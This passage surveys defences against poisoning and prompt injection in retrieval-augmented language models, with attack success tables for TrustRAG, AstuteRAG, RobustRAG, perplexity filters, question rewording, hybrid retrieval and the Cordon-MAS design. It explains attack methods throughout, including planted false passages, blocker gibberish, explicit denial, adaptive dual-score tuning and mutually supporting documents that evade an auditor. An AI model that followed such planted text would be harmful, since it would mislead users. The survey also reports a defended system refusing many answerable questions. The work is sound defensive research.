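*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence with two stages. The first stage sorts the passages' embeddings into two clusters. Several false texts written for one question tend to have similar embeddings, so this stage discards a tight cluster if its passages also share much of their wording. A single planted notice does not form such a cluster, so it passes through. In the second stage, the generator writes what it can about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, sets aside those that seem malicious or irrelevant, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

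*Astute RAG* (2024) presents a method for coping with poor search results, and researchers have since tested the method against attackers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes its three steps. The model first writes passages from memory, choosing how many to write. It then compares these with the retrieved passages, each labelled with its source, to find agreements and conflicts and drop unreliable material. It can repeat this step. Finally, it writes one answer for each group of passages and picks the most reliable, based on the sources, how often they agree, how thorough they are and its own confidence.

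RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*) has the model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage, or each small group of passages, and then combines the answers in software.

### Why one false passage can sway only one answer

In the library example, RobustRAG would ask the model the same question five times. The answers would be "5 pm", "5 pm", "5 pm", "I don't know" (from the story-time notice) and "9 pm". The software ignores the abstention, extracts the keywords from the other four answers and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps a keyword if the count reaches the threshold

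*μ* = min(*α* × *n*, *β*)

Here *n* is the number of answers that were not abstentions, and the operator sets *α* and *β*. With *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 3, the threshold is 1.6, so the defence keeps "5 pm", which has a count of three, and drops "9 pm", which has a count of one. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

Repetition within the planted notice doesn't increase its influence, because each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count. An instruction in the notice to ignore all other passages also doesn't affect the other four answers, because the model reads each passage separately.

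The result depends on the settings, though. Xiang and colleagues used *α* = 0.2 for short answers, with ten passages. In the library example, that *α* would lower the threshold to 0.8, so "9 pm" would survive and the model would have to choose between two closing times.

RobustRAG also comes with a certificate, a proof that no planted text of any kind could change a particular answer. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question that the software settles by majority vote. If the attacker gets *k*′ passages into the top *k*, they push out the *k*′ lowest-ranked genuine ones. For the certificate to hold, the leading answer among the remaining genuine passages must beat the runner-up by more than *k*′ votes. In the library example, 5 pm has three votes and no other answer has any, while one planted passage can add only one vote for 9 pm.

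For free-text answers, the proof takes more computation. The software works out which keywords would always pass the threshold, which never could, and which the attacker could push over it. It then runs the model on every possible combination and records the worst answer.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the weights, the question and the defence, but it applies only to one question with one set of passages, one model and a fixed number of planted texts. Computing it requires clean passages and the right answer. Researchers can therefore measure how many test questions have a certificate, but a live system can't certify that a given answer is safe.

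Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question with Google Search and allowed the attacker to control one. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the keyword method certified 38% of questions with Mistral 7B and 34% with Llama 2 7B, meaning the answer was proved to stay correct whatever the attacker wrote in that passage. On Natural Questions, it certified 26% with Mistral and 31% with Llama 2. Under two attacks, Mistral answered 62–64% of Natural Questions correctly and Llama 2 answered 55%. More than a third of these correct answers were therefore not certified, and a better attack might change them.

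The certified share falls to zero when half the passages are false. Xiang and colleagues point out that nobody could answer reliably when false passages outnumber useful ones. The real library has only one page listing its Saturday hours, so one false page would tie the vote.

### Six generators, five defences

In the DenialRAG experiments, Zhurekbay and colleagues tested all five defences on six of the eight generators they had attacked, again with one planted passage and five retrieved. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR, in per cent) of their own attack, explicit denial, on Natural Questions.

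| Generator | No defence | Paraphrased question | Sceptical instructions | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89 | 78 | 86 | 53 | 77 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 72 | 81 | 50 | 52 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 76 | 46 | 48 | 33 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 64 | 18 | 41 | 68 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 55 | 19 | 36 | 8 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60 | 52 | 28 | 26 | 62 | 8 |

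With RobustRAG, attacks succeeded 8–18% of the time on every model. With sceptical instructions added to the prompt, the success rate ranged from 18% to 86%. The instructions reduced it from 69% to 19% on GPT-5.2 but had almost no effect on Mistral. AstuteRAG's results varied just as widely, and it made no difference on DeepSeek.

Each figure comes from 100 questions, so the next table averages over all five types of planted passage and all three datasets to give steadier estimates. It covers the same six generators, again in per cent.

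| Generator | No defence | Paraphrased question | Sceptical instructions | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74 | 68 | 70 | 58 | 55 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 70 | 60 | 58 | 30 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 72 | 40 | 57 | 26 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69 | 65 | 21 | 53 | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 70 | 20 | 57 | 8 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46 | 42 | 17 | 33 | 43 | 9 |

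Defences seem to carry over best between model families when they rely least on the model's judgement. RobustRAG uses the model only to read passages one at a time and leaves the counting to software, and it lowered the ASR by 37–57 points on every generator. Results varied far more for the two defences that rely most on the model to weigh evidence. Sceptical instructions lowered the ASR by 3–53 points, and AstuteRAG by 3–65.

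Paraphrasing the question does not depend on the generator, and it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by a consistent 3–6 points across model families, which is too little to be useful. TrustRAG's second stage does rely on the generator's judgement, yet its effect was also consistent, at 13–18 points.

Better models do not always make better use of a defence that relies on the model's judgement. AstuteRAG helped Llama 3.1 8B much more than GPT-5-mini. It did better than RobustRAG on GPT-5.2 but worse on Mistral, so an operator who tested only GPT-5.2 would choose the weaker defence for Mistral.

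How well sceptical instructions work also depends on the wording of the planted text. On Llama, they cut the success rate of direct injection from 87% to 58%, averaged over the three datasets, but cut that of explicit denial only from 86% to 79%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a passage is harder to suppress when it already explains away the conflict. On Mistral, the instructions did not help against either attack.

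A warning in the prompt can backfire. Dahal and Xiong told Llama 3 8B in the prompt to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one poisoned passage per question, the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The reason isn't clear, though it may be partly that their wording differed from InstructRAG's. An operator might well write a similar instruction.

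### RobustRAG's weak spot and its price

RobustRAG's results were much worse on HotpotQA, where answering requires facts from more than one passage. The attack success rate, averaged over the six generators and five attacks, was 30% on HotpotQA, compared with 15% on Natural Questions and 11% on MS-MARCO. Direct injection still succeeded on Llama 44% of the time, and explicit denial 42%.

The method probably explains this. If one page names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither page alone is enough to tell where the film's director was born. The model abstains on both pages or guesses, while the planted passage contains a complete answer. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG for questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into parts.

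Two other groups tested RobustRAG's keyword method on Llama models of the same size, using PoisonedRAG with one false text per question. Dahal and Xiong used an adaptation they call KeywordAgg. The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after the defence.

| Experiment | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Zhurekbay and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 56 → 17 | 55 → 38 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 73 → 27 | 81 → 50 |
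| Dahal and Xiong, Llama 3 8B | 64 → 42 | 60 → 60 |

All three groups found the defence weaker on HotpotQA, but they disagree by more than 20 points about how well it works. In Dahal and Xiong's test, it prevented 15 successful attacks on HotpotQA and introduced 15 others. Different thresholds could explain some of the disagreement, since a low threshold lets through a keyword that appears in only one answer. In contrast, RobustRAG cut the ASR on HotpotQA from 29% to 6% in one test that retrieved ten passages and scored replies with a judge model instead of a text search. This suggests that the weakness depends partly on the number of passages retrieved and the scoring method.

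The defence also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. Zhou and colleagues measured the percentage of questions answered correctly from clean documents, with and without the keyword method. Mistral Nemo is a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI.

| Generator | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 69 → 57 | 78 → 54 | 82 → 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 → 61 | 71 → 54 | 79 → 72 |
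| GPT-4o | 76 → 45 | 82 → 54 | 81 → 56 |

On Natural Questions, all three models did worse with RobustRAG than with no documents. GPT-4o scored 76% from its own knowledge and 45% with the defence. The comparison would be less harsh for a library's system, because no model has learned the library's opening hours, but it shows how much information is lost when the defence reduces passages to keywords.

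Xiang and colleagues found that their defence barely reduced accuracy on questions with short answers. With the keyword method, Mistral 7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA rose from 69% to 71%, and Llama 2's on Natural Questions fell from 57% to 56%. The only marked drop on such questions was seven points, for Mistral on RealtimeQA, with a variant that combines the model's word probabilities instead of keywords. The researchers retrieved ten web pages per question with Google, so the answer probably appeared on several of them. Zhou and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, so their figures should be treated with some caution, but an ordinary document store is more like their test than like a Google search. Longer answers also got worse in Xiang and colleagues' own tests. When the models wrote biographies, which GPT-3.5 scored out of 100, the keyword method lowered Mistral's score from 78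 to 65 and Llama 2's from 72 to 62.

The two groups also report different slowdowns for RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues measured it with Mistral 7B on one data-centre graphics card and found it 1.2 to 3.7 times slower than an undefended system. Zhou and colleagues counted 11 model calls per question and found it 11 to 12 times slower, while TrustRAG and AstuteRAG roughly doubled the time. RobustRAG's separate calls can run in parallel, which may explain the gap.

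### When false documents are in the majority

RobustRAG counts answers, so it fails when most of the answers come from false documents. TrustRAG's clustering works best in that case. Zhou and colleagues raised the poisoning rate on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B from 20% (one false document) to 100%. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Defence | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
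| None | 73 | 93 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| RobustRAG | 27 | 46 | 63 | 75 | 83 |
| AstuteRAG | 11 | 18 | 19 | 24 | 29 |
| TrustRAG | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

TrustRAG answered 83% of the questions correctly even when every retrieved document was false. Those answers presumably came from Llama's training data, which would not include a hospital's protocols. The published table probably contains a copying error, because AstuteRAG's figures for MS-MARCO are identical to InstructRAG's for HotpotQA. The rows for Natural Questions don't have this problem.

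With one false document, the 9% here is hard to reconcile with the DenialRAG experiments, in which TrustRAG only lowered the ASR of the same attack on the same model from 56% to 47%. Zhurekbay and colleagues' version may have done little beyond the clustering stage. Their ASR for the whole defence was 47% on Natural Questions, 53% on HotpotQA and 54% on MS-MARCO, compared with 50%, 47% and 47% when Zhou and colleagues ran the clustering stage alone. Scoring could also explain the difference, since Dahal and Xiong found that TrustRAG often mentions the false answer in order to reject it, and a text search counts that as a successful attack.

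In the broadest comparison, a benchmark study, Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against 13 attacks and found similarly mixed results. Defences that only try to detect poisoned texts had a negligible effect on most attacks. Changes to the prompt or the retrieval procedure worked against attacks that make a system refuse to answer, but gave limited protection against false answers. Combined defences did best but stopped only some of the attacks.

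### Filtering gibberish and rewording questions

A filter can also score the text of each document with a separate language model and discard documents that read strangely. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity(*x*) = exp(−(1/*n*) ∑ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₍before i₎))

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the scoring model gives each token based on the tokens before it. Ordinary prose scores low because it is fairly predictable, while a random string scores high.

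Shafran and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to score about 680 of their blocker documents and 250 genuine ones. The blockers averaged 291 and the genuine documents 16. The published AUC of 0.05 presumably has its direction reversed, in which case the filter would rank a random blocker above a random genuine document about 95% of the time. Because the scoring model is separate from the answering model, the filter works the same way whichever family writes the answers.

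Zhou and colleagues dispute this result because the perplexity of clean and malicious documents overlapped considerably in their own test. The two groups probably measured different kinds of documents. Blocker documents end in gibberish, but PoisonedRAG's false paragraphs read like ordinary text. The *Chicago Fire* passage would easily pass a perplexity filter. An attacker who needs a tuned string can also limit its perplexity. Thornton kept every planted document below 100, not far above the 50–80 he gives as typical of technical documentation.

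Paraphrasing the question works much better against blocker documents than against false passages. Shafran and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write five versions of each of 50 questions, then submitted them to the system with the original blocker in place. The table gives the percentage of questions jammed, as a range over the three kinds of refusal. Without paraphrasing, these attacks jammed 32–72% of questions.

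| Generator | Questions jammed after paraphrasing |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10–16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4–5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 4–10 |
| Vicuna 13B | 4–5 |
| Mistral 7B | 2–4 |

The retriever usually still returned the blocker for 60–80% of the reworded questions, so missed retrieval explains only part of the drop. The attacker had tuned the gibberish to one exact wording of the question, and it mostly stopped working when the wording changed. The claim in a fluent false passage stays the same however the visitor words the question.

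Rewording questions also makes the system lose some answers. With Llama 3.1, 10% of the reworded questions lost an answer the system had given before, and 8% gained one. Vicuna 13B lost 14% and gained 6%. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo reworded a question about why people celebrate the Holi festival "in hindi" by translating it into Hindi, and Llama 2 replied with an explanation of Passover. An attacker could also tune one blocker against several wordings, which would take several times the computation. Shafran and colleagues did not try this.

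Rewriting the blocker documents brought jamming below 10% in every case, but the researchers consider this defence unrealistic because an operator would have to rewrite every document that enters the store. Retrieving ten passages instead of five helped less, and the attack still jammed 51% of questions on Llama 2 7B and 26% on Vicuna 7B.

### Searching by keyword as well as meaning

Hybrid retrieval changes which passages reach the model. It combines the usual comparison of embeddings with BM25, a long-established formula that scores documents by the words they share with the question:

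score = *w* × *v* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

Here *v* is the embedding score and *b* the BM25 score, both rescaled to between 0 and 1 for each question. Thornton tested this on his computer-security corpus, where searching by embeddings alone had returned both planted documents in 38% of attempts. With *w* set to 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, the retriever never returned both. The tuning had made the documents similar in meaning to the question without adding the question's words to them.

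An attacker who knows about the keyword search can tune for both scores at once. Thornton tried this 25 times at each setting, and the retriever returned both documents every time. He reports success rates of 20–44% because he also required the documents to stay out of the results for harmless questions. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed would do much better. This test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so the rates aren't comparable with the 38%.

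Thornton recommends setting *w* to 0.5 or below, but his own results support a higher value. The attack tuned for both scores succeeded 20% of the time at 0.7, 36% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3, while all three settings stopped the simpler attack. He did not measure how changing *w* affects the quality of ordinary search results.

The most common attack in the research on these models would probably defeat hybrid retrieval unchanged. PoisonedRAG's texts and DenialRAG's passages begin with a copy of the user's question, so they contain all its words, and keyword search might even rank them higher. Since the retriever runs before the generator, any protection it gives should apply equally to Llama, Vicuna and Mistral.

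### Keeping raw documents away from the model that answers

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cordon-MAS* that a model can detect a contradiction in its passages and still repeat the false claim. When they asked DeepSeek-Chat to check its passages for contradictions and ignore suspicious information, it still presented the attacker's claim as its own view in 24% of answers, down from 34%.

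Their system therefore never shows the documents to the model that writes the answer, and divides the work into four roles:

- An extractor reads the documents and turns them into short structured claims, such as "library, closes on Saturday, 9 pm", with the source attached.
- An auditor compares the claims and rejects risky ones.
- A gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
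- A synthesiser writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

A planted order or a persuasive explanation should lose its force when the extractor reduces it to a bare claim. The auditor scores the risk of each claim *c* as

*R*(*c*) = *I*(*c*) × (1 − *S*(*c*))

*I* measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and *S* is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim that scores above 0.65. A false closing time with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9, so the auditor rejects it. But if only one genuine page gives the library's hours, the true claim also has no support and gets the same score.

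This may partly explain why the system is so reluctant to answer. Without any attack, it answered 60% of questions across five datasets, and only 40% on HotpotQA. It got 78–86% of the questions it answered right, compared with 46–67% for an ordinary system that answered everything. If refusals count as failures, it got about 49% of all questions right, compared with 53% for the ordinary system.

With Yu and colleagues' defence, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 2.1% against an attack designed to survive filtering and rewording, compared with 27.5% for an undefended system. RobustRAG was the best existing defence at 14.3%, while TrustRAG and paraphrasing made almost no difference. Yu and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen 2.5 32B as the generator. The ASR stayed between 0% and 6% on two datasets, even though the undefended rates ranged from 4% to 52%. This supports their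 view that the protection comes from the arrangement rather than the model, but they tested no Llama, Vicuna or Mistral models. Smaller models might also write worse claims as the extractor.

The 2.1% is probably optimistic. Each dataset contributed only 50 questions, and on SciFact a second sample of 100 gave an ASR of 26.5%, compared with 2% in the first. An attacker can also exploit the auditor's test by planting several documents that support each other. Such documents got past the auditor 70% of the time and through the whole system 63% of the time.

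### Guard models

Meta's guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard, are classifiers separate from the generator, so an operator could also put them in front of Mistral or Vicuna. Llama Guard 3 is meant to detect hazardous content, so it is unlikely to flag a false closing time. Prompt Guard might catch the order to recommend a bookshop, but the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues usually got past detectors of this kind.

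The Cordon-MAS experiments include a check aimed more directly at poisoned passages. DeepSeek-Chat, a general model rather than a trained guard, first labelled the whole set of retrieved documents as dangerous or safe. If the label was dangerous, it ignored the documents and answered from its own knowledge. Over two datasets, the ASR fell from 34% to 10%, but the check required a second model call.

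### Moving the software from one family to another

A defence's code may not work on another model family even when the idea does. Dahal and Xiong ran TrustRAG, KeywordAgg and the cautious prompt only on Llama models, because they had written the code connecting the defences to the model for Llama. On Mistral 7B they could run only the detectors, which use the retriever's similarity scores and don't depend on the generator.

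Small differences in how models reply can also break a defence without any error message. RobustRAG recognises an abstention by searching for the phrase "I don't know". If a new model writes "The passage does not mention this" instead, the software counts that sentence as an answer and adds its words to the tally. The RobustRAG variant that combines word probabilities needs the probability of every possible next token, which an operator can read from any downloaded model but a hosted service may not supply.
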